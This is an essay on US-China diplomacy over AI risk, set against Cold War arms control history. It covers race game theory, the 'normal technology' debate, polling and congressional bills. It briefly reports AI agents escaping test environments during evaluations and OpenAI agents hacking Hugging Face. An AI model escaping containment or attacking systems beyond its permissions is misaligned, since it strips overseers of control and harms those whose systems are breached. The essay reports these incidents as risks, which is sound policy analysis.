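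The wider record counts against the idea that Trump's concern covers military AI as a whole. In 2024, under Biden, the United States supported a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain. A year later it voted against a similar one, which passed 167 to 5. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation warned that the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in the week of the Shenzhen meeting with an agreement to hold more talks. Opposition from countries including the United States and Russia had weakened the text, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

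On 4 December 2026, 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, which was reviewing a treaty they reject (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). Perhaps Trump's officials dislike the UN more than the rules, and would accept rules from Xi that they refuse from Mexico. After Shenzhen, Bessent did describe an understanding on human involvement in military decisions. If they object to the rules themselves, the concern covers only who gives the order to launch, which is even narrower than military AI.

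### Keeping powerful models from terrorists

Bessent's own priority at the Beijing summit was a civilian technology that others might use as a weapon. He announced that the two "AI superpowers" would set up a protocol, particularly to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models (AFP, *Bessent to CNBC*, 2026). A month earlier, the AI company Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, describes that announcement as the turning point in the push to restart talks with China.

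This agenda resembles nuclear non-proliferation, in which states that already have the bomb try to keep others from getting it. Leaders can easily like such an agreement because the main burden falls on somebody else. Bessent was "very satisfied" with how leading American companies had released their models so far and did not want to stifle innovation. In the same interview he said keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance", and Lawder, reporting for Reuters, quoted him as wanting the most innovation together with the highest level of safety. Nothing in these remarks suggests he thought an American laboratory might build something it could not control.

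Governments cannot secure open models as they secure plutonium, because anyone can download, modify and run the models without the developer's knowledge. Nor can they recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Almost all Chinese models are open, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, and the Trump administration encourages open American models too. To keep powerful models from terrorists, China would have to stop releasing them openly, which is its main way of spreading its technology. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to press for that, because Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. That leaves an exchange of tests and safeguards, which is worth having but much less than Bessent's aim implies.

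### False comfort or a first step

The main objection to a narrow agenda is that it does not reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Neither a rule about nuclear command nor a ban on terrorists' access would stop a company from building a system that escaped its control. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in summer 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also reported escapes that summer during cybersecurity evaluations, according to another CNAS publication, by Ben Hayum.

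Narrow rules could even do harm if they made people feel safer than they were. A president who has announced that humans will control military AI may consider the subject closed, and voters may agree. A promise to keep a human in the loop of a nuclear command system can also give false reassurance, because software may have selected everything that person sees. The Arms Control Association notes that a growing body of expert research identifies risks that these promises do not fully address.

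People who favour small agreements reply that larger ones are impossible without the channels and trust that small ones create. Chatham House valued the 2024 statement partly because it showed that major powers could agree on the topic. MacCarthy and Schonander would have each side start by sharing its methods for dealing with a short list of technical risks, without negotiating. Red lines might come later, once some trust had returned. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought experts together to discuss AI and national security. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits these unofficial meetings with helping to prepare government talks in Geneva in May 2024.

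The Geneva talks are also a reason for caution. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The two governments had not resumed the dialogue by the Beijing summit two years later. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association still found no active discussions between the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice. Unlike the 1963 hotline, a statement creates nothing that anyone has to maintain.

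A narrow agreement's potential to grow probably depends on its subject. Talks about terrorists using AI are more promising than talks about who authorises a nuclear launch, because experts would have to compare how they test models before release and keep them inside a safe environment. MacCarthy and Schonander include testing and containment on their agenda, along with alignment, the work of making models do what people intend. Anyone worried about loss of control would want to discuss the same techniques, so officials could begin that conversation even if their president didn't share the worry.

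## The case that it does not extend to AI

In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed that a nuclear war "cannot be won". Two months earlier Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", probably referring to AI in general, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Someone who believes both has little reason to apply the habits of nuclear diplomacy to AI. Rivals share an interest in preventing a war that nobody can win, but a president who thinks somebody will win at AI will mostly want it to be the United States.

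Two different arguments lead to this position. One is that AI will determine which country is strongest, so the real danger is losing. The other is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, so comparing it with nuclear weapons is misleading. It is hard to believe both, because a technology that spreads slowly and usefully through the whole economy is unlikely to give one country a decisive victory.

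### Losing as the main danger

Vice President JD Vance made the first argument at a Paris summit in February 2025. He told foreign leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not about AI safety, the subject of an earlier conference, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He said that building power plants and chip factories would win the AI future and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The United States then did not sign a joint document that China and about sixty other countries signed, according to Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*. Vance treated caution mainly as an obstacle, though he added that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", a caveat that Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking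 AI Agenda*, recorded with approval.

The administration made the race official policy that July. In a statement at the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to the plan's introduction, which CNAS reproduced with its researchers' comments in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan also had federal agencies test the most advanced models for national security risks and invest in biosecurity, so its drafters knew that AI could be dangerous. But they left managing the danger to Americans, and their main aim in international bodies was to counter Chinese influence.

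The drafters compared this to the space race, which is a poor precedent for refusing to negotiate. In 1967, two years before Americans landed on the Moon, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear weapons from orbit, and both continued to race after signing it.

Axios' *Trump's America-First AI risk* sets out the reasoning. China acquires American technology by theft and by making foreign companies take local partners. It has talent, political will and long-term investment, and lacks only the best chips. It turns what it learns into cheap cars, drones and solar panels, which drive competitors out of business and gather data abroad. If China gained a decisive advantage in AI, American economic and military dominance would disappear, and some people think Western liberal democracy could too. Axios calls this a rare belief that Trump and Biden share, so a different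 president might not drop it.

Anyone who accepts these steps will probably dislike limits on AI for two reasons. First, American companies would find it hard to cheat because courts, reporters and whistleblowers would expose them, while outsiders are less likely to catch a Chinese laboratory. Second, the American lead is short. Trump put it at about a year in September, when he told reporters that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). A one-year pause would leave the lead roughly unchanged if both countries stopped work, but would erase it if only the Americans did.

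Whether the United States could accept limits on AI and still win depends largely on what winning means. David Sacks, whom Trump chose as his AI adviser, said on a podcast that the armies of the future would be AI-powered drones and robots. But he then defined winning in commercial terms, as the whole world consolidating "around the American tech stack", which roughly means American chips, cloud services and models. The United States could win that contest for customers while agreeing not to build the most dangerous systems, because most customers don't need them. A limit on the most advanced AI looks like surrender only to someone who thinks those systems will decide wars, or that the first country to build superintelligence in the researchers' sense will be able to dominate the rest.

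### When both sides can lose

The usual reply is that both countries can lose this race. A simple game shows what a president must believe for that reply to hold.

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to accept limits on their most advanced AI or to race. For the United States, the outcome is worth 3 points if both accept limits, 5 if only China does, 0 if only the United States does, and 2 if both race. China's scores mirror these. The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough size matter.

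Now suppose there could also be a shared catastrophe, such as a loss of control, that would take 100 points from each country whichever of them caused it. If the chance of this is 5% when either or both countries race, and zero when both accept limits, each country loses an average of 5 points in every outcome except mutual limits.

| Outcome | American score if a shared catastrophe is impossible | American score with a 5% chance of one |
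|---|---|---|
| Both accept limits | 3 | 3 |
| The US races, China accepts limits | 5 | 0 |
| The US accepts limits, China races | 0 | −5 |
| Both race | 2 | −3 |

If a shared catastrophe is impossible, the United States should race whatever China does. Racing earns it 5 points instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. China reasons in the same way, so both race and get 2 points each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would gain from an agreement not to race, but each would also gain by breaking it.

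If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the United States does best by matching China. If China accepts limits, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by accepting them too and 0 by racing. If China races, the United States loses less by racing as well. A president in this position wants a deal and mainly needs confidence that China will keep it. At 2%, racing alone has the same payoff as mutual limits, and below 2% it has a higher one.

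That 2% dividing line depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If a president counted human extinction as a loss of 10,000 points instead of 100, the line would fall to 0.02%. The president would then have to be almost certain that AI could not cause extinction to keep preferring the race.

But the president would have to think that the catastrophe could happen even if the United States were ahead and an American company had built the system. A president who expected only careless or hostile Chinese laboratories to lose control of their AI would have one more reason to race.

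Confidence in the American lead could also make Trump less willing to accept limits. If he expected to come out ahead when both countries raced, he might value that outcome at 4 points, compared with 3 for mutual limits. With no risk of a shared catastrophe, he would then reject even a deal that China was certain to keep, so better inspections would not change his mind. He would prefer the deal once the chance of catastrophe passed 1%.

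People who favour racing can answer that Chinese domination would itself be a catastrophe, and score it at −50 instead of 0. Holding back alone then looks much worse. But the new score doesn't change the comparison when China keeps its promise, so it is a better argument for strict checks than for refusing to talk.

Racing may also raise the risk, as Ord warned. If the chance of catastrophe were 5% with one country racing and 8% with two, the United States would do better to hold back even while China raced, because its payoff would be −5 rather than −6. Few politicians argue for holding back in that case, and it is hard to imagine a president campaigning on it.

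Trump's officials have acted as though AI poses some risk. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), by December 2026 the administration was in effect requiring companies to get approval before releasing advanced models. The White House's SI Force had also given developers of such models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. These measures contradict the race argument less than they may seem to, because they reduce the chance of an American accident without giving China anything. A president can therefore regulate AI as a danger at home and still see no reason to negotiate over it. But American auditors can't prevent a Chinese accident, and a president who worried about one would eventually have to raise it with Xi.

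### An ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known version of the second argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that people stay in charge of a technology and that it spreads only as fast as people and organisations change. The term doesn't imply that AI is trivial, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI even if laboratories keep producing better models, especially in places such as hospitals, where mistakes can do serious harm.

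Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between how capable an AI system is and how much power people give it. A company can restrict a system's access, monitor it and audit it, as companies already do with dangerous machinery and with their own staff. They consider a catastrophic loss of control speculative but do not rule it out, and they think drastic measures against it would do a lot of harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

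For a president, the comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker if powerful AI can't be kept in a few hands. Plutonium is scarce and difficult to make, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can restrict powerful AI for long, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of building a given model keeps falling. They would rather strengthen defences at the points where attacks arrive. For example, a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user plans to sell something or commit fraud, so they think an email provider's filters are a better place to stop the fraud.

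Limiting AI would also sacrifice more than limiting nuclear weapons, because AI has civilian value. A country that dismantles a warhead gives up only some military power, while one that stops training better models may give up medicines and economic growth. In Paris, Vance compared AI to the steam engine, which no government ever proposed limiting by treaty. In 1922, however, the main naval powers agreed to limit steam-powered battleships. Countries can use an ordinary technology to build weapons worth negotiating over, so the comparison supports talks on military AI about as well as it supports having no talks.

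If AI spreads over decades, the case for racing is also weaker, because there is no point at which a country wins, and a one-year lead in the laboratory matters less than how well a country's businesses and public services use the AI they have. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, worried that a belief in imminent superintelligence would push American leaders towards harsher chip restrictions on China than the benefits justified. He also objected to treating AI as a matter for national security forums because civil rights groups and poorer countries have little voice there, an objection that applies even more to a meeting between two presidents.

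Some of O'Shaughnessy's evidence is now out of date. He credited supposed AI discoveries to the scientists who had recast old problems in a form that AI could handle, and he wrote that developers might soon run short of data and money. AI systems have since done much original scientific work. Hashim and colleagues reported that in the first week of December 2026 the National Security Agency called for immediate upgrades to cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

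This kind of news weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less, because their main claim is about how quickly people adopt AI, not how capable it is. A more serious objection is that slow adoption protects nobody from a system that does harm before anyone has adopted it; Hugging Face, for example, had not chosen to use the OpenAI agents that hacked it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since accepted part of this. In November 2025 they published a statement of common ground in *Asterisk* magazine with some of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people do, and that such a system would not be normal if somebody built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, and that governments should watch for secret, runaway growth in AI's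 abilities. The groups still disagree, mainly about whether and when such a system will arrive. A president who sided with Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably refuse to negotiate a ban on superintelligence, but would still want some warning if a Chinese laboratory was close to building it.

### Voters and Congress

A president who races to develop AI also needs voters to tolerate it, and most Americans seem uneasy. A poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). In a September 2026 poll that Quinnipiac University funded itself, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could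 threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared that result with four other surveys, and all five leaned negative.

The 77% support that Salvador cited for a deal with China against terrorists' use of AI is also evidence in favour of talks, and Trump's own allies published that figure.

These polls are weaker evidence against racing than they look. None of the three results shows whether Americans would slow down if China did not, which is the choice that worries supporters of the race. The 73% combines people who are very concerned with people who are only somewhat concerned. People who say AI is developing too fast may be thinking about jobs or electricity. Americans have also grown more worried about AI's effects on the environment over the past year, according to *‘It doesn’t take a genius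 to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an AP report published in Fortune. A poll that Hashim and colleagues published in their newsletter, Transformer, is more relevant because it found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. But voters could want a slowdown and still be wrong about how China would respond.

Congress has been more cautious than the public. On 23 July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. Obernolte's office presented it as a way to protect people from catastrophic risks "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive", so its sponsors accepted the AI race and wanted to make it safer. According to a summary from Trahan's office (2026), developers who broke the rules would pay up to $1 million per violation per day, and the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders when a catastrophe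 was imminent.

In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as waiting in committee. Later that month, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those eleven had reached the House floor. Trahan has since published a revised version of the FRONTIER Act that would let a new Commerce Department regulator block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues wrote on 4 December that Obernolte was still talking to Trahan but had not formally signed on to the new version.

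Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a much stricter bill on 23 September, two days before Trump met Xi in Washington. It had no number at the time. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems as those that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Fortune reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

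Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. They fear that the United States would accept limits while China races. The bill only partly addresses that fear, by requiring the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. On the day Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for a more modest agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", Roll Call reported.

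Democrats take over Congress in January 2027. Any bill the present Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump could veto whatever the next Congress passes. Congress can request and fund talks with China, but the Constitution leaves negotiating to the president.

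## Did presidents' fear of nuclear war produce arms control?

A president who fears a weapon can open talks about it without asking Congress. People who expect Trump's nuclear concern to extend to AI assume that a president's concern leads him to instruct negotiators, and that those instructions lead to terms both sides sign. The Cold War is the best test of that assumption. John F. Kennedy and Ronald Reagan both feared nuclear war, and both signed treaties that the Senate approved. But Richard Nixon signed a major agreement without showing much fear of nuclear war, and Jimmy Carter, who feared it greatly, signed one that the Senate never voted on.

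Showing that a president's fear of nuclear war led to a treaty is much harder than showing that the fear came first. It requires a record from the time showing that the president was afraid and gave an order as a result. It also requires a reason to think that a calmer president would not have signed the same treaty.

### Kennedy after Cuba

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. The hotline between Washington and Moscow is the clearest product of that fear. During the crisis, Khrushchev had announced his terms over Radio Moscow to save time. Kennedy said in a speech at American University on 10 June 1963 that a direct line would help the two governments avoid dangerous delays and misreadings in a crisis. Diplomats signed the hotline agreement in Geneva ten days later.

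Historians can therefore trace this case from the fear to the terms signed within eight months. But the idea predated the Cuban missile crisis. In April 1962, American negotiators had proposed rapid communications between heads of government as a small part of a plan for general disarmament that was never adopted. After the crisis, both leaders wanted rapid communications for their own sake.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty has a more complicated origin. It was the two powers' first important limit on nuclear weapons, seventeen years after the failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. In the American University speech, Kennedy also announced talks in Moscow and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. In July he sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow, who reached agreement in ten days. The treaty banned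 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need.

In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain proposed almost the same terms as the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, and the Soviet Union turned them down. The crisis therefore cannot explain the terms, but it may help explain why Khrushchev later accepted them, since he had lived through it too. His quarrel with China may also have been a reason. Kennedy had favoured a test ban for years, and radioactive fallout in milk was alarming American parents. In March 1963 Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers.

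Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, though it did a lot for public health.

### Reagan in the autumn of 1983

Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October describes an advance tape of *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war with the Soviet Union wipes out Lawrence, Kansas. The film left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. This fear of war could lead to negotiations, but it could just as easily lead to more missiles if he sought a stronger deterrent.

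On 18 November, two days before the broadcast, Reagan recorded his next thoughts about the film, which were about public relations. He called it "anti-nuke" propaganda. His Secretary of State, George Shultz, was to appear on television right after the film and say it showed why the administration should keep doing what it was doing. About 100 million Americans watched the film, according to the notes published with Reagan's diary.

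The entry for 18 November also contains better evidence that fear affected policy. That day the Defense Secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs briefed Reagan on the complete plan for responding to a nuclear attack, which he found "most sobering". Reagan and Shultz discussed a small group of government experts on the Soviet Union who could help set up channels to Moscow. Reagan also wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended to attack.

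Many historians have tried to trace that remark to Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise earlier that month in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Parts of the Soviet military reacted as though it might be real. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exercise quotes a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which described Soviet helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. If Reagan knew about this by 18 November, his diary entry looks like a response to a near miss.

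The surviving papers don't establish that Reagan knew about the Soviet alert. Apart from one intelligence bulletin of 10 November, the State Department's historians found no document informing him or other senior officials of it, and they wrote that what prompted his remark "remains unclear". But in a 2009 interview cited by the National Security Archive (2013), his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said that the Soviet reaction had been on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia from 8 to 14 November, and that the two of them had discussed it several times. A recollection from 26 years later is weak evidence against the files, though the files may have gaps. The public version is incomplete. The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025) describes how the State Department quietly deleted records about the exercise from its official history.

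Reagan could have reached his conclusion about Soviet paranoia from travellers' reports, without hearing anything about nuclear weapons on helicopters. On 16 November McFarlane sent him a memorandum saying that observers back from the Soviet Union all reported a high level of anxiety there. Reagan met Shultz that afternoon to discuss a direct channel to Moscow, and wrote his line about paranoia two days later.

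Historians also disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. The 1990 board thought that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". In *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) treat this finding as the strongest evidence that the danger was real. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, used archives from across the former Warsaw Pact and concluded the opposite. He found that the Soviet programme for detecting a surprise attack, often blamed for the scare, was little more than a research project in 1983. Miles accepts that some people in the West may sincerely have believed in a near miss that never happened.

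Reagan's beliefs matter more here than the Soviet files, because a president can act on a false alarm as readily as on a real one. On 14 June 1984 he wrote in his diary that perhaps the Soviets "are scared of us", and that he wanted to explore this face to face with their new leader, Konstantin Chernenko. The National Security Archive presents this as his conclusion from a CIA memorandum about a "stunning array of indicators", but the memorandum is dated five days after the diary entry. When Reagan read it, he called the events "really scary", according to Jones and colleagues, but by then he already wanted to talk to Chernenko.

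Reagan never met Chernenko. According to the notes to Reagan's diary, the Soviet Union had pulled out of the Geneva talks on intermediate-range missiles on 23 November 1983 in protest at new American missiles in Europe. Nuclear arms talks did not resume until March 1985. For more than a year, Reagan feared nuclear war and wanted to negotiate, yet the two governments agreed on no new limits on nuclear weapons. The most they achieved was a risk-reduction measure in July 1984, an agreement to add fax transmission to the hotline.

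### Reykjavik and the INF Treaty

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader the same month. At their first summit, in Geneva that November, he and Reagan declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, a statement that Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed in Shenzhen. Reagan and Gorbachev took another two years to agree on a treaty.

The best record of Reagan giving an instruction based on his convictions is from early 1986, after Gorbachev wrote to him proposing nuclear reductions. Some officials wanted to dismiss the letter as a publicity stunt. Reagan refused, according to diary entries quoted in *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025). He told them to say that the United States shared the overall goals and wanted to work out the details.

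That October the two leaders met in Reykjavik. Over two days their discussion moved from a 50% cut in long-range weapons to the abolition of all nuclear weapons, and the minutes show that Reagan was willing. The talks broke down over the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a shield against missiles. Gorbachev wanted to confine testing to laboratories for ten years, and Reagan refused because he thought the shield would protect people if somebody cheated or a madman got hold of a missile. Reagan's fear of nuclear war therefore led him to seek the abolition of nuclear weapons, but also to pursue the shield that prevented an agreement.

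In February 1987 Gorbachev offered to negotiate a deal on intermediate-range missiles without a settlement on the shield. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let each side inspect the other's sites. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

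These terms, like those of the test ban, predated the fear that supposedly produced them. In November 1981 Reagan had proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Some of its supporters in the Pentagon expected Moscow to refuse. In both cases American officials had already drafted most of the deal, and the big change was that the Soviet leader agreed to it.

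### Nixon and Carter

Nixon's agreements are good evidence that arms control doesn't depend on a president's fear of nuclear war. In October 1969 he secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces, hoping to scare Moscow into helping him end the Vietnam War. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki the next month. Nixon may have feared nuclear war in private, but a president preoccupied with that fear would probably not have used the threat of nuclear war to bargain.

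Nixon had other reasons to negotiate. The Soviet Union was catching up in missile numbers, and Congress was reluctant to pay for American missile defences, which survived a Senate vote in August 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), add that Nixon wanted an overwhelming vote for an arms agreement so that people would see him as a skilled statesman. In May 1972 he signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each side to two defensive sites, and an Interim Agreement that restricted the construction of long-range missiles for five years. Neither limited the number of warheads on each missile, partly because the Joint Chiefs would not have supported a ban on multiple warheads.

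Carter came to office promising a step towards eliminating all nuclear weapons. He never lost his horror of them, and said in his farewell address that an all-out nuclear war would release more destructive power every second than the whole of the Second World War. Within days of his inauguration he asked for a study of deep cuts. He then set aside a nearly finished treaty inherited from Gerald Ford and sent his Secretary of State to Moscow in March 1977 with a much more ambitious proposal, which the Soviet Union rejected.

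The two sides did not sign SALT II until June 1979, when relations were much worse. Carter withdrew it from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. His concern about nuclear weapons had made him ask for more and wait longer, and the delay may have prevented the treaty's ratification. Both governments still largely observed its limits until 1986.

### Conviction, protest, scientists and Gorbachev

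Scholars have argued most about Reagan. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer argued that he turned from confrontation to conciliation in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took office. She attributed the change largely to the film, the war-plan briefing and Able Archer. Her strongest evidence is the timing. In a speech on 16 January 1984, Reagan stressed the two countries' common interest in avoiding war, and his tone was quite different from that of his earlier speeches.

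But Reagan had already begun to reach out by February 1983, when he held a long private meeting with the Soviet ambassador that Shultz had arranged. January 1984 was also the start of an election year, which gave a president accused of recklessness a strong reason to sound peaceful. And although the film depressed Reagan, his diary shows that by the time it was broadcast he planned to use it to defend his existing policy.

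Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) argues instead that Reagan had hated nuclear weapons for decades and built up American forces partly to get Moscow to negotiate. Several facts support this account. Miles points out that the "evil empire" speech of March 1983, though famously hostile to the Soviet Union, also called for the eventual elimination of the world's nuclear arsenals. Reagan had also confronted the likely death toll of a nuclear war early in his presidency. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes the outline of a war-plan briefing warning that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans if the country had no civil defence. Lettow's account also better explains Reykjavik, where Reagan went further than one would expect from a few frightening weeks three years earlier.

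Reagan's lifelong dislike of nuclear weapons can't explain why the treaty came in 1987 and not in 1983, because it was much the same in both years.

Jeffrey Knopf argued in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest can push American governments into arms talks by putting votes at risk, strengthening critics in Congress, and supplying ideas that sympathetic officials take up. Reagan opened talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, after huge demonstrations in Europe, and on long-range weapons in June 1982, the month when as many as a million people marched in New York for a freeze on nuclear weapons. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave protesters much of the credit for the test ban, especially Women Strike for Peace, which campaigned against fallout. Protest seems better at getting governments to begin talks than to finish them, since the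 freeze movement had faded by the time Reagan signed the INF Treaty.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista credited scientists who worked across the two blocs with a large part in arms control. In 1986, for example, American scientists set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, with Soviet permission, to show that outsiders could monitor a test ban. Soviet scientists also argued that Moscow could easily overwhelm an American missile shield and so had little need to stop it. The physicist Andrei Sakharov made this case publicly in Moscow in February 1987, about two weeks before Gorbachev separated the missile treaty from the dispute over the shield. Evangelista thought such people could have a large effect in the Soviet Union because power was so centralised. Few of them could reach the leader, but if they persuaded him, he could change policy quickly.

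That explanation depends on having a leader who would listen. Goldfien argues that Gorbachev contributed at least as much as Reagan to ending the Cold War. Voters couldn't remove Gorbachev, so he could pursue the cooperation he wanted without worrying about looking weak. He replaced the veteran foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, with an ally, and made concessions on inspections that his predecessors had refused. Goldfien finds the same combination of a hard-line elected leader and a conciliatory autocrat in the peace between Israel and Egypt in the late 1970s. But Goldfien chose two successes, so his cases can't show how often the combination fails.

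Gorbachev's arrival best explains the timing, since it was the largest change between the collapse of the talks in 1983 and the treaty four years later. Reagan's convictions still mattered, because not every Republican would have accepted what Gorbachev offered. In April 1987 Nixon and his former Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, publicly warned that the proposed missile deal could weaken the defence of Europe, but Reagan went ahead. His fear of nuclear war probably had its greatest effect at that point, when a draft existed, the other side was willing, and experienced people were advising him to hold out. A president who feared AI would also need a willing counterpart and a workable draft.

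### Why senators trust hawks

Reagan also had an advantage at home because he was a hawk, a leader who prefers confrontation to compromise. An old saying holds that only Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, could have gone to China. Kreps and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain why the Senate might trust a hawk's treaty more than one from a dove, a leader who prefers compromise.

In the model, a president's payoff is (1 − m) + g × m/(m + f), where m is the share of resources the president's country spends on its military, f is the rival's share, and g is how much the president cares about gaining an edge over the rival. The first part falls as m rises because military spending leaves less for everything else. The second part rises as m grows relative to f. Hawks have a higher g than doves.

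Suppose each country spends 4% of its resources on its military and a treaty would cut both to 3%. A rival that cheated would stay at 4%. If g is 0.25 for a hawk and 0.09 for a dove, the payoffs are as follows.

| President | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.085 | 1.095 | 1.077 |
| Dove | 1.005 | 1.015 | 1.009 |

The hawk gains from the treaty only if the rival complies, while the dove gains either way, having wanted to spend less even without a treaty. A senator who has not seen the intelligence can therefore infer from a hawk's signature that the rival is likely to comply, but a dove's signature gives no information about compliance. The most extreme hawks sign nothing, because even the smallest cut the rival would accept is more than they are willing to make.

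A dovish president can overcome the problem by winning the endorsement of a senator who specialises in defence. Such senators tend to be hawkish, so they usually want something in return, which Kreps and colleagues call the ratification premium. Other senators can still trust the endorsement even when the president has plainly made concessions to get it, because a specialist who expected the rival to cheat would have demanded more.

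Carter had to concede more to win support for SALT II than Nixon did for SALT I. Nixon promised the Joint Chiefs a new submarine and a new bomber, programmes that Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do anyway". Carter needed Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator respected on military matters, who wanted real increases in the defence budget of at least 4% to 5%. Carter had asked for 3% and resisted going higher for months before he announced about 4% on 12 December 1979. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan less than two weeks later. Kreps and colleagues cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell's judgement that the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in August.

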